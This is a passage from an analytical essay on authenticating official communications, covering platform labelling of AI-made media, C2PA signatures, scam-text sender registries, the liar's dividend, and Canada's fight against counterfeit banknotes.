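The State Department paid to sign the passport chips, but a different department had to pay to check them, and it had other priorities. A ministry that signs its videos will depend in much the same way on social media companies to check the signatures. ICAO's assembly was still calling on its members to check passport signatures in 2025, so the problem isn't only American.

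### The EU's Entry/Exit System

Since October 2025, European countries have been replacing passport stamps with the Entry/Exit System, which records non-EU visitors' faces, fingerprints and passport details. All 29 participating countries have had to use it fully since 10 April 2026. By August it had recorded more than 160 million entries and exits and more than 50,000 refusals of entry, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026).

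Very few of the refusals were for forgery. eu-LISA (2026), the agency that runs the system, counted 19,985 refusals in the first three months of the year. Officers gave false travel documents as a reason in 142 cases and false visas or residence permits in 58, together about 1% of the total. The most common reason, in 7,202 cases, was that travellers couldn't justify the purpose or conditions of their stay. These figures cover only the border posts where the system was already running, and they don't show how officers spotted the false documents.

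The system also catches people who use genuine documents under different names, which a chip signature cannot detect. The European Commission told the German news agency dpa that the system helped uncover about 100 cases of identity fraud in its first two and a half months. That is seven to eight per million recorded crossings. eucrim's *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026* (2026) describes a man in Romania who was travelling under two identities and had been refused entry several times.

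Border posts can't always keep the checks running. Macdonald (2026) reports in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* that authorities have had to switch the system off when it was overwhelmed, so officers couldn't collect biometric data. The system has also led to false accusations. In November 2026, Pasola reported in *Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban* that a growing number of British travellers had been wrongly accused of overstaying. If a border post fails to record someone's exit, their record looks the same as that of someone who never left.

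### Where official content could be checked

An official video passes through several companies' systems before anyone sees it, and each could check it without asking the viewer to do anything.

| Place | What it could check | What it can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Social media platform | Credentials in the file, on upload | Whether an unsigned video is forged |
| Messaging app | A signature, on the recipient's phone, so that messages stay encrypted | Who sent a copy with no credentials |
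| Phone network | Whether the sender may use a name or number | Whether the message is true |
| Browser | The website's certificate, which it already checks | Whether a similar address belongs to a forger |
| Search engine | Whether a page is on a government's list of official sites | Whether the notice on it is still in force |
| Broadcaster | The publisher's signature, and the story itself by calling the ministry | What happens if hackers take over its signal |

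Broadcasters are the closest equivalent to a bank with trained staff. The *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, advises them to verify that an item shows what it claims to show, as well as to authenticate it. It recommends using several tools at different stages and not treating any of them as conclusive. However, most people see official videos on social media, where software makes nearly all the decisions.

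### What platforms keep and show

Journalists and researchers have tested platforms by uploading AI-made pictures and videos and counting how many received an AI label. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran such a test in October 2025 on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of its 516 posts. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items. Every platform except Instagram had improved. In September, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The test used files from ten popular generators, all carrying standard signals that AI had made them.

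| Test | What the testers posted | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 items on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 items on the same five | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Marked output of ten generators on four platforms | 61% |

The three tests used different generators and partly different platforms, so the rise from 33% to 61% isn't a precise measure of progress. Some failures happen because companies use different signals. IPTC (2026) reports that Instagram recognised some images made with Meta's generator, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't. It explains that Meta had put the information in an older metadata field that the others ignored.

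Rijsbosch and colleagues also had experts examine 500 posts already in circulation on sensitive subjects such as elections and public safety. The platforms had labelled only 33% of those the experts identified as deepfakes. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views, more than the Ukrainian surrender clips received in total in two weeks.

These tests measured labels on AI-made content, not on genuine official content. A platform that can read a generator's signal could read a ministry's signature with much the same software, so the results give a rough idea of how often the signature would be noticed. They probably overestimate it, since platforms have promised to label AI but few have promised to show that a video came from a government. Rijsbosch and colleagues also found that platforms commonly strip the signals after upload, so anyone who downloads the video and reposts it elsewhere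 would pass on a copy without them.

Many platforms sometimes use credential data internally without displaying it, Andy Parsons of Adobe, a C2PA leader, told Indicator. C2PA's July 2026 guidance lists LinkedIn and YouTube as displaying credentials, though in February Microsoft's researchers had seen the "Cr" icon only on LinkedIn. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* says the icon is meaningless if it is part of the picture, so platforms have to display it in their own interface.

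A platform can also wrongly label a genuine warning as AI-made. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists nine platforms that say they look for signatures and similar signals, but finds only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal a wrong AI label on their work.

### What the law requires of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms have to assess and reduce risks to elections, public security and public health, among other things, and can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The law lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one way to reduce these risks, but doesn't require them. Guidelines on elections go further, recommending that platforms label deepfakes clearly and keep the label when users reshare the post.

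Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that neither the law nor its public guidance specifies what a label should look like or how platforms should detect deepfakes. Platforms often rely on the uploader to declare that a video is AI-made (*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, 2026), and a forger has no reason to do so. The law also concentrates on marking fakes and doesn't require a platform to keep or show a ministry's signature.

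California's law is closer to what a ministry needs. As signed in October 2025, it will apply from 1 January 2027 to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They must check files for provenance data that follows a widely used standard, tell users when it shows that a file came from an AI tool or a camera, and let them inspect the data. They also can't knowingly remove this data or digital signatures where keeping them is technically feasible.

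A ministry's video should therefore be more likely to keep its credentials. But the duty to tell users covers AI tools and cameras, and the law doesn't clearly require a platform to display the publisher's name. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted only one violation per day, ignoring the law for a year would cost a company about $1.8 million, which is trivial for the largest platforms.

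### Registered senders and official numbers

Governments can also protect the channel, which is often easier than protecting each message. Text messaging needs this protection because companies that send texts in bulk can usually choose the name shown as the sender, and phones group messages with the same name in one conversation. In late 2021 and early 2022, scammers used this to place fake messages below real ones from the Singaporean bank OCBC, and 790 customers lost S$13.7 million.

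Singapore set up a register of text-message sender names in March 2022 and made it compulsory in January 2023. Networks check the name on each message against the register, and they began showing unregistered names as "Likely-SCAM". Since July 2024 nearly all government agencies have sent their texts under a single name, gov.sg, so people have only one name to remember. Australia chose a similar system, with a start date of 1 July 2026.

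Singapore's regulator reported that scams by text message fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. The fall is encouraging, but some of it would probably have happened anyway, because the starting point was the height of the OCBC scam and the register was still voluntary. In April 2017, phone companies in Britain began blocking texts that falsely carried the name of the tax authority, HMRC, which later reported a 90% drop in complaints about such messages.

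Text message scams fell, but the total number of scams that Singapore's police recorded rose from about 31,700 in 2022 to 51,500 in 2024. Some scammers moved to services that the register doesn't cover, such as Apple's iMessage, and the 2026 fraud with the fake prime minister began on WhatsApp. In November 2025 the police ordered Apple and Google to stop accounts on their messaging apps from imitating gov.sg and other official names. Two months earlier they had ordered Meta to act against Facebook scams that impersonated government office-holders, with a fine of up to S$1 million if it didn't.

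Phone calls are harder to protect. Large American phone companies have had to sign the caller's number digitally since June 2021, but the signature can get lost when a call crosses an older network, and it covers only the number, not the person speaking. People can avoid this problem by calling an official number themselves. In Britain, customers of most large banks can dial 159 to reach their own bank, and Singapore has a helpline, 1799, for anyone who suspects a scam. A government could offer the same service for doubtful official messages, as long as it can staff the line during an emergency.

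Email has the most complete version of this check. The owner of an email domain can tell other mail services to reject messages that falsely claim to come from it. In February 2024 Google began requiring large senders to authenticate their messages to Gmail users, and it reported 65% fewer unauthenticated messages that year. No law required Google to do this. Google benefits from the check because unwanted email annoys Gmail users, and it could impose the rule because senders want to reach them.

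### Who pays when a screen shows a forgery

Quercioli and Smith's formula suggests that a platform will spend little on checking official videos. Its expected loss is the share of videos that are forged, times the chance of missing one, times the chance that somebody makes the platform pay, times the amount it would pay. The last two are close to zero. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and EU law protects them as long as they don't know about illegal content or remove it promptly once they do. People who share a forged video rarely lose money either, because nobody refuses it the way a shop refuses a fake note.

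A platform may even earn money from a forgery. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected earning about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. Companies with such incentives will probably need outside pressure to check official content.

**Liability** would make the platform pay for its mistakes, as a shop does. Governments have started by moving the cost of fraud towards the companies best able to stop it. British banks have had to reimburse many victims of payment fraud since October 2024. Since December 2024, Singapore has made banks and phone companies cover some phishing losses if they neglected their duties, though not when the victim authorised the payment. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed that a platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up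 should repay banks that have refunded customers.

Liability works less well for a fake evacuation order, because the harm is hard to value in money. It could also lead platforms to remove genuine warnings. Suppose a platform has to pay €10,000 for every forged official video it shows, but loses only €10 of advertising when it removes a genuine one. It would save money by removing any video with more than about a 0.1% chance of being forged. If one in a hundred official-looking videos were forged, that could mean removing nearly all the unsigned ones. Shops don't reject banknotes this readily, because refusing a genuine note may lose them a sale. Liability is therefore best limited to paid advertisements and to forgeries the issuer has already reported.

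A legal duty suits the narrower job of keeping and showing credentials, because the platform doesn't have to judge whether a video is real and a regulator can easily test whether it has complied. The regulator could upload 200 signed official videos to each platform every quarter and publish the results, much as the ECB publishes its list of tested machines. If a platform showed the publisher's name on 61% of them, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. Passport chips show what can happen when a duty is incomplete. Congress required visitors to carry the chips without making sure that anybody checked them, and GAO could only recommend that Homeland Security do so.

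Voluntary adoption is the quickest approach to start, and it worked for banknote detectors in copiers and for Gmail. Its record with labels is weaker. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but in March 2026 Indicator found that Meta's generator didn't seem to attach Content Credentials and that Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that the results showed nobody could take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously. That is a little harsh, since four of the five platforms had improved in five months without any legal duty. Their managers did know, however, that European and Californian rules were coming. TikTok joined the steering committee in July, according to C2PA (2026), and a future test will show whether that changes what its users see.

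Governments buy advertising on these platforms for vaccination campaigns, tax deadlines and army recruitment. Without waiting for new laws, they could make it a condition of the contract that the platform keeps their credentials and shows their name. Several governments buying together would be harder to refuse.

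## What a missing or a valid signature proves

Even if every platform showed the publisher's name on signed videos, people would still see many official-looking videos with no name. How suspicious a missing name should make them depends on how often genuine videos reach them without their signatures.

### Working out what a missing mark means

If a ministry's coverage is *c* and the survival rate of its signatures is *s*, a checker finds a mark on a share *cs* of genuine copies and nothing on the remaining 1 − *cs*. Suppose that forgers never manage to produce a valid mark, so every forgery arrives without one. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence comes in, then gives

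odds of forgery after finding no mark = odds beforehand × 1 ÷ (1 − *cs*)

The odds of forgery are the chance that a message is forged divided by the chance that it is genuine, so a 50% chance of forgery means odds of 1, and a 99% chance means odds of 99.

Every genuine euro note has security features, and they nearly always stay readable. If *cs* is 0.99, missing features multiply the odds of forgery by 100, so a 50% chance that a note is fake becomes 99%. But if a ministry signs 90% of its videos and the signature survives on 30% of copies, *cs* is 0.27. A missing signature then multiplies the odds of forgery by 1.37, and a 50% chance becomes 58%.

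| | *c* | *s* | Odds multiplied by | Chance of forgery, if 50% before | Chance of forgery, if 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 99% | 92% |
| Every video signed, most marks survive | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 91% | 53% |
| Most videos signed, most marks survive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 84% | 37% |
| Most videos signed, few marks survive | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 58% | 13% |
| Few videos signed, few marks survive | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.03 | 51% | 10% |

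Since *cs* cannot exceed the smaller of the two shares, a ministry should work on whichever is lower. If only 30% of marks survive, signing the last 10% of its videos would raise the 58% to 59%, while tripling the survival rate would raise it to 84%.

Current values are probably close to the bottom row. Only 5.8% of the 31,734 images that people had run through the Japanese company Uravation's AI image checker carried a C2PA record, according to Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026). This figure doesn't measure *cs* for official photographs, since some of the records came from AI generators and people chose which images to check. If *cs* were 5.8%, a missing record would raise a 50% chance of forgery to 51.5%. Judging by appearance wasn't a good substitute, since the checker rated only 39.9% of the images whose records showed the use of AI as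 likely to be AI-made from how they looked.

A valid signature is much stronger evidence, even when few copies carry one. Suppose forgers get a valid signature onto a share *f* of their forgeries by stealing a key or deceiving a press officer. Finding a valid signature then multiplies the odds of forgery by *f* ÷ *cs*. If *f* is one in a thousand and *cs* is 0.27, the odds fall to 1/270 of what they were, and a 50% chance of forgery becomes 0.4%. Newsrooms can therefore use valid signatures years before they can conclude anything from missing ones.

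### A promise to sign every emergency order

No ministry will reach a *cs* of 0.99 for everything it publishes. A ministry might reach it for emergency orders, because there are few of them and the law limits who can issue them.

Platforms commonly strip credentials, and the resulting low survival rate looks like the main obstacle. The ministry can overcome it by also putting every signed order on one public page, so the mark doesn't have to survive on the copy. The survival rate is then the chance that a resident can reach the page. If the ministry lists 999 of every 1,000 orders and people can open the page 99% of the time, *cs* is 0.989, and failing to find an order there multiplies the odds of forgery by about 91.

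Before the ministry could promise to sign and list every evacuation order, as a gazette lists every statute, it would have to define evacuation orders by law, for example as any order under a particular section of the civil protection act. Otherwise people would argue over whether a police chief's post on X counted. Every mayor, fire chief and dam operator with the power to order evacuations would need access to the signing system, because one small town's order in an ordinary Facebook post would break the promise for the whole country. The ministry would also have to publish a start date, because its older orders are unsigned.

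Staff would need to sign and list an order before sending it, and they may not have time to do so when a dam fails. Templates prepared in advance would cut the delay to a few minutes. Orders that police officers give on the doorstep or through a loudspeaker should be explicitly exempt, since nobody should have to wait for a web page before obeying them.

The same preparation helps with videos. The technology journalist 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, lists five tasks after a broadcasters' summit in Tokyo in October. Broadcasters should sign footage in the camera, use a certificate that names the organisation, audit what their content management system keeps, require C2PA support when they buy equipment, and measure how many credentials survive production. The audit is probably most urgent for a ministry, whose website may strip the signature when it resizes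 a video. Signing in the camera matters less for an order, which is mostly text.

It is hard to show that a ministry has kept a promise to sign every genuine order. If an auditor checks 300 genuine orders and finds every one signed, the true share of unsigned orders could still be as high as 1%. (By the "rule of three", with no failures in *n* cases, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*.) A small country may take decades to issue 300 evacuation orders, but it could collect evidence faster by using the same procedure for drills and road closures.

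Residents also need to know what to do if an order is missing from the page. Suppose staying at home in a real flood does 50 times as much harm as evacuating for nothing. Leaving then makes sense if there is at least a 1 in 51 chance that the order is genuine. Somebody who starts at even odds should ignore an unlisted order only if *cs* is at least 0.98, and somebody who starts out 90% sure that the order is genuine should ignore it only if *cs* is above 0.997. A ministry should therefore never tell people to ignore any order that isn't on its page. It is safer to tell them to ring the emergency line while they pack.

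### Recordings that no office will sign

A communications office signs what it decides to publish. It won't sign a leaked recording of a cabinet meeting, a private call between ministers, or a minister's off-the-record remark. A police force won't sign a bystander's video of an officer hitting a protester. For all of these, *c* is zero, so a missing official signature multiplies the odds by 1 and is no evidence either way.

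A witness's phone might sign the video, but most phones don't, and a witness may not want to attach a record of when and where they were filming. Unmitigated Risk's *Challenges in Digital Content Authentication and the Persistent Battle Against Fakes* argues that complete adoption is unachievable, citing photographers who still prefer antique Leica cameras.

Viewers could misjudge one kind of recording by applying what they know about another. Suppose that 30% of the clips about some event are forged and nobody signs anything, so a clip has a 70% chance of being genuine. Years later, broadcasters and ministries sign their footage, and 90% of genuine clips carry a readable signature. Of every 100 clips, 7 genuine and 30 forged ones are now unsigned, so an unsigned clip has only a 19% chance of being genuine. A bystander's video would look much less credible, although nothing about it had changed.

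The calculation is correct for a clip picked at random, but the viewer usually knows what kind of clip it is. If only 5% of genuine phone clips carry a signature, an unsigned phone clip still has a 69% chance of being genuine, almost the same as before the viewer checked for a signature. The viewer has to ask whether a genuine recording of that kind would normally be signed.

### The liar's dividend

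A politician caught on tape benefits when people don't make that distinction. In 2019 the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of dismissing a genuine recording as fake. The more people hear about convincing forgeries, the more plausible the excuse becomes. Making it takes the liar almost no effort, while the person who made the recording has to defend it before anybody discusses what it shows.

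The best experimental evidence comes from the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, who ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched videos of real political scandals, then read a made-up response from the politician involved. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support, among both supporters and opponents, than those who apologised or stayed silent. The false claim helped mainly when participants had read about the scandal and made little difference when they had watched a video of it.

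The result for video is encouraging, but the researchers collected their data before AI could produce convincing video cheaply. People now have better reasons to doubt a video, so the experiment needs repeating. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found that warnings about deepfakes made voters disbelieve genuine videos, which also suggests that the excuse could start to work on video.

Dismissing a recording as a deepfake doesn't always work. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a recording of him and another politician was a deepfake, pointing out that samples of their voices were publicly available. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) classifies the public replies to his post. In 23.4% of them, people told him to take responsibility for what he had said, and in 5.5% they told him he wasn't important enough to fake. People trusted his denial less than a post about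 an actual deepfake. But people who reply to a politician's post aren't typical of the public, and the two posts came from different people, so this shows only that a bad reputation can make the excuse hard to believe.

### Macron and the riots of October 2026

On 17 October 2026, protests in France over the cost of living turned into riots and looting. Donald Trump blamed Muslim migrants, without evidence. Four days later, in Qatar, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of exploiting the violence. "We’ve seen AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France," he told reporters. He didn't say which images he meant or how he knew they were false, according to ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), an Associated Press report.

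Macron was right that such images existed. One appeared to show an elderly couple stripped of their clothes by rioters in Paris. *Fake et intox record ont cherché à ternir les manifs en France* (Zaki, 2026) reports that the image received 10 million views and that a French news channel repeated the story, but that prosecutors had no matching complaint and fact-checkers used watermark detectors to show that AI had made the picture. Two days before Macron spoke, *Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées* (Loupia, 2026) reported that elected politicians and a police union had also passed on AI images without checking them. He could therefore have named a good example.

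The riots were also real. Police arrested more than 2,600 people that day, and news agencies filmed fires and clashes. Because Macron named no image, his remark could seem to cover all of this. AgoraVox TV's *MACRON, le pire COMPLOTISTE de France ?* (2026), a French opinion programme, summed up his position as "everything is false, it was AI". His reported words didn't go that far. But a vague accusation lets supporters dismiss footage they dislike and lets critics say the president is denying the obvious.

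*Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that officials who call something fake should name the clip, give a method others can repeat, and publish a correction if they are wrong. It also says the omission doesn't prove Macron was dismissing real footage. Both points seem fair. An official can meet the standard in two sentences, and the elderly couple's picture would have passed easily.

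### Signing real footage to defend it

Anyone who publishes genuine recordings can make it harder for liars to dismiss them as fake by signing them early. If a ministry signs and timestamps the full recording of a press conference, the minister can't plausibly claim a month later that an embarrassing exchange in it was AI-generated. A newspaper that signs its own footage puts its reputation behind the footage and can prove that it hasn't changed since it was signed, but can't prove that the scene was real.

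An article from IBC, an annual broadcasting trade show, describes what happens without such a system. In April 2022 a forged BBC report with the BBC's logo blamed Ukraine for a missile attack that had killed 57 people at a railway station. Laura Ellis, then the BBC's head of technology forecasting, recalled that "the only thing we could do was tweet denials". Signatures on the BBC's real reports would have exposed the forgery only if viewers had known that every genuine report carried one, which is the coverage problem again.

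Suspilne, the Ukrainian public broadcaster, has started signing its content during a war in which both forged and genuine images are disputed. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two professional cameras that sign photographs as they are taken, and for services to transfer and process the files. SSL.com, which sells certificates, provided them for free. Visitors to the broadcaster's website can open a "cr" mark beside a picture to see who published it and how it was edited. CEETV's *BBC* (2026) reports that the British foreign ministry supported the funding.

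Suspilne's signing project began with photographs, with audio and video to follow, and was still in beta in July 2026. Its two cameras can cover only a tiny part of a war. The broadcaster can also sign pictures from other cameras when it publishes them, but their record is weaker because it starts at the newsroom and not at the scene. Suspilne's staff say that people can now quickly distinguish its content from synthetic images. That holds for visitors who open the mark on its website, but there are no published figures on how many do, or on whether a signed photograph has ever settled a dispute. Still, the project shows that a newsroom under great pressure can build signing into its daily work with modest equipment.

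Signing puts people who can't sign at a disadvantage. As the liar's excuse stops working for signed recordings, it becomes more believable for unsigned ones. This is the fall from 70% to 19% in the earlier example, and it would benefit a politician who wants to discredit a leaked recording. Newsrooms can help by checking a witness's video, contacting the person who filmed it, and publishing it under their own signature. Viewers can then see from the signature that a known newsroom stands behind the video, and the witness can stay anonymous.

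### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature can't prove that a scene is true or reveal events that nobody recorded, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*. For example, a signature on Donald Trump's Kharg Island video would have been valid even though the video was made with AI.

A valid signature is also of little use to people who distrust the issuer. In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup after the release of a video of President Ali Bongo, who hadn't appeared in public for months. They believed the video was fake, but Bongo later confirmed it was real, according to *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021). A signature from the presidency wouldn't have reassured them, since they suspected the presidency of hiding the truth about him. Independent reporters in the room with Bongo would have been more convincing.

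**Genuine footage in the wrong place** is a more common problem, and it requires no forgery. On 24 October 2026, a week after the French riots, the news channel CNews showed protesters covering their faces in Tirana, Albania, and told viewers they were in Paris. The channel apologised about 15 minutes later and blamed a mix-up with international video feeds in the control room. The same day, Franceinfo showed Albanian water cannon as live pictures from Lyon and corrected itself after three minutes. Both were honest mistakes by professionals, but other people mislabel footage on purpose. EDMO's *so much the worse for the facts*, from a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, describes how old riot footage circulated in several languages as footage of unrest in Paris after a French football victory, although no such unrest had occurred.

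If the Albanian footage had been signed, the signature would have been valid with either caption, because the caption isn't part of the file. This is why the Center for Information Technology Policy tells newsrooms to check an item's claims as well as its origin. A signature could even make things worse if viewers see a trusted name on an old clip and mistake it for current news.

But the signed record also contains the best evidence against this kind of misuse. The timestamp shows when the publisher signed the clip, and an optional assertion can give the place. A control room could set its software to display both beside every incoming feed. With that setting, staff would have seen "Tirana" before the pictures went on air. For ordinary viewers, a ministry should put the date, place and any expiry time in the picture itself and repeat them in speech. "This order is for the east bank, on Tuesday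 3 March" is harder to reuse next year than "leave now". Platforms could help most by showing the signing date next to the publisher's name.

**Altered images from official accounts** are harder for an issuer's admirers to explain away. In January 2026, the account of Kristi Noem, the US homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest of civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong. The official White House account then posted a version altered to show her crying, which looked realistic, unlike the cartoonish AI images the account often posts. When people objected, Kaelan Dorr, the White House deputy communications director, replied that the "memes will continue", according to Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026).

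David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that calling the picture a meme seemed like an attempt to pass it off as a joke. Zach Henry, a Republican consultant, said that people who spend a lot of time online would immediately recognise it as a meme, but their grandparents might not. Many grandparents would presumably mistake a realistic picture from the White House for a photograph.

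A White House signature on the altered picture would have been valid, since the White House account posted it. The record might have mentioned the edit, but only if the editor had used software that supports Content Credentials. The change came to light because Noem's account had already published the original, so anyone could compare the two.

A government that wants people to rely on its signature in an emergency should therefore set rules for what it signs. It could refuse to sign any realistic image that staff have altered without saying so. It should also use one certificate for emergency orders and another for political messages, with different names on the label. Someone who distrusts the president's press office might then still believe the flood agency.

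### Does an official mark give governments too much authority?

Some critics think governments shouldn't run authentication systems at all. Unmitigated Risk predicts that authentication problems will make governments the main providers of authentication services, a job it thinks they do badly. It also expects governments to make these systems compulsory, with lasting damage to privacy. Another worry is that once people are used to an official mark, a government could treat anything without one as unreliable, including a witness's video of its own police. The Macron and Levy Armstrong cases give some support to this worry, because in one a president cast doubt on images without saying which ones, and in the other an official account published a misleading image.

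The case for official marks starts with their narrow scope. A ministry's signature certifies only that the ministry published the statement, and the ministry is the natural authority on that, just as only the ECB can say which notes it issued. Anyone with the public key can check the signature without asking the government's permission. Signing also limits the government, because a ministry that has signed a false statement can't later deny having made it. If governments refused to sign, forgers would still imitate ministries and platforms would still decide which videos to label or remove, so the public still wouldn't be free to judge for itself.

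On balance, the case for official marks is stronger, as long as governments mark only their own output. A dishonest government that signs its statements leaves a record of its lies, but the power to certify other people's recordings as fake would let it suppress true ones. Communications offices will sometimes have to call a recording a forgery, but they should do so as one party to the dispute, with evidence that a newspaper or a court can test.

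The label on a signed video should read "Published by the Ministry of the Interior" and not "Verified" or "Authentic", which viewers could take to mean that the content is true. No law should require private citizens to sign what they film, which answers most of the privacy objection. Opposition parties, newspapers and campaign groups should be able to get certificates on the same terms as a ministry, from an authority that the government can't order to withdraw them. Regulators should check whether platforms are hiding unsigned videos that criticise officials. A platform might do that without being told to by the government, because signed videos are easier to defend when somebody complains.

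## Responding to forgeries and replacing weak designs

Sometimes so many forgeries get past the checks that people stop accepting the genuine item, as happened in Canada in the early 2000s. In 2001 shops between Windsor and Montréal began finding fake $100 notes on good paper, with a copy of the colour-changing foil patch that the Bank of Canada, the central bank, had spent 16 years developing. *The Canadian Journey*, a history by Bank staff Moxley, Meubus and Brown, reports that at the worst point about 10% of Canadian retailers displayed signs refusing $100 notes.

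The Bank was already replacing its notes, but the first replacement made things worse. It had planned to print on a new material, a layer of plastic between two sheets of paper, but the supplier withdrew in December 1999. The Bank instead issued its new $10 note on cotton paper in January 2001, with three shiny maple leaves as an improvised substitute for the image the plastic would have carried. By 2004 there were 1,292 fakes for every million genuine $10 notes, and 601 for the $20. The rate for all notes together was 470 per million, according to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police assessment *Counterfeit Currency in Canada* (2007).

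In 2002 the Bank adopted a plan to improve the notes, teach people to check them, work with police and prosecutors, and remove old notes from circulation. In 2004 it issued $20, $50 and $100 notes with a holographic stripe, a watermark, a see-through number and a colour-changing thread, and it upgraded the $10 and $5 notes over the next two years. Its staff trained shopkeepers and bank tellers and wrote a statement on the harm counterfeiting does, which prosecutors used at sentencing. The police set up dedicated teams in Toronto, Montréal and Vancouver. The Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006* set a public target of fewer than 100 ppm by 2009. In 2011 the Bank began issuing polymer notes.

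The table shows the fakes that people accepted, which the police call "passed". Counts from 2014 onward come from the RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency*. Earlier counts come from the Bank of Canada's annual report and briefings, including *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2020) and *Renseignements concernant la contrefaçon des billets de banque au Canada* (2024). Rates marked "about" are estimates based on the number of notes in circulation in nearby years.

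| Year | Fakes passed | ppm |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 552,700 | 470 |
| 2005 | 402,568 | 326 |
| 2006 | 287,088 | 221 |
| 2007 | | 133 (July) |
| 2009 | 66,687 | 45 |
| 2010 | 53,536 | 35 |
| 2013 | 48,354 | 29 |
| 2014 | 62,418 | about 35 |
| 2015 | 16,445 | about 9 |
| 2016 | 17,504 | 9 |
| 2017 | 22,794 | 11 |
| 2018 | 33,437 | 16 |
| 2019 | 33,732 | 15 |
| 2020 | 18,965 | 8 |
| 2021 | 17,228 | 7 |
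| 2022 | 15,332 | about 6 |
| 2023 | 17,043 | about 7 |
| 2024 | 22,478 | 9 |
| 2025 | 42,204 | about 14 to 17 |

The peak is approximate, since the police counted 648,000 fakes in 2004, almost 100,000 more than the Bank did.

### Which measures deserve the credit

Canada's counterfeiting rate had already fallen by 93% by 2010, before the country's first polymer note, but polymer often gets the credit for reducing forgery. Coin World's *Canada's use of polymer for notes thwarts forgers* (2016) relays a broadcaster's report that polymer caused a 74% fall in fakes in 2015, and a police constable quoted in *Counterfeit currency* (Schroeder and Scott-Doornink, 2023) says it contributed to the decline since 2011.

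Polymer worked well at first. When three quarters of Canada's notes were polymer, only 0.56 fakes turned up for every million polymer notes, according to Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate ‘extremely low’ for Canadian polymer notes*. Forgers were still copying the remaining paper notes, but they later learned to imitate polymer. Figures by series in the Bank of Canada's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian bank notes* show that imitations of polymer notes rose from 6,474 in 2016 to 28,426 in 2019, from 37% of all fakes to 84%.

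The evidence is better for the upgraded paper notes of 2004 to 2006. Moxley and colleagues report that nearly three quarters of the fakes found in that period copied older series, although by the end of 2006 those series made up only about 13% of most denominations. Even if old notes had averaged half of all notes over the two years, forgers would have copied them three times as often as the new ones. So the new features probably deterred many forgers, but the Bank got the full benefit only by removing the old notes that forgers could copy instead.

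Police work also mattered because a few groups made many of the fakes. One group in British Columbia accounted for roughly a fifth of the value of all fakes passed or seized in 2004. In Winnipeg, the supply dried up after police arrested the leader of a 16-member group in 2005.

The RCMP's 2007 assessment also suggests that criminals moved to credit and debit card fraud, which had grown to almost $400 million a year while counterfeiting shrank to $4 million. It attributes the fall in counterfeiting to this move in one passage, but lists the move as only one of several causes in another. Card fraud would explain why some professionals left counterfeiting, but not why the remaining forgers preferred to copy the old series.

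The effect of training is the hardest to isolate. The Bank reported that shops were checking notes better, and the share of shops refusing $100 notes fell to between 2% and 4%, but that may be because shops were seeing fewer fakes. A watermark stops a fake at the till only if somebody checks it, so training deserves some of the credit for the new notes' success. Better notes and the removal of old ones probably contributed most to the fall in counterfeiting, followed by police work.

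The target let outsiders judge the Bank of Canada's performance, though it didn't stop any forgers. The counterfeiting rate in 2009 was 45 ppm, less than half the target (Bank of Canada, 2010). The Bank now aims to stay below 30 ppm.

The number of fakes passed in Canada is rising again. It nearly doubled in 2025, and police seized another 154,622 before anyone could spend them, more than three times as many as in 2024. Offset presses produced 62% of Canadian fakes in 2025, up from less than 2% in 2007, which suggests that organised groups with industrial equipment have largely replaced people with home printers. The Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2025* says a new $20 note is due in early 2027, followed by a new $5. Western Standard, a news site, reports that the $20 will be the first Canadian note to combine three-dimensional and moving features.

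### What happens to a suspect note

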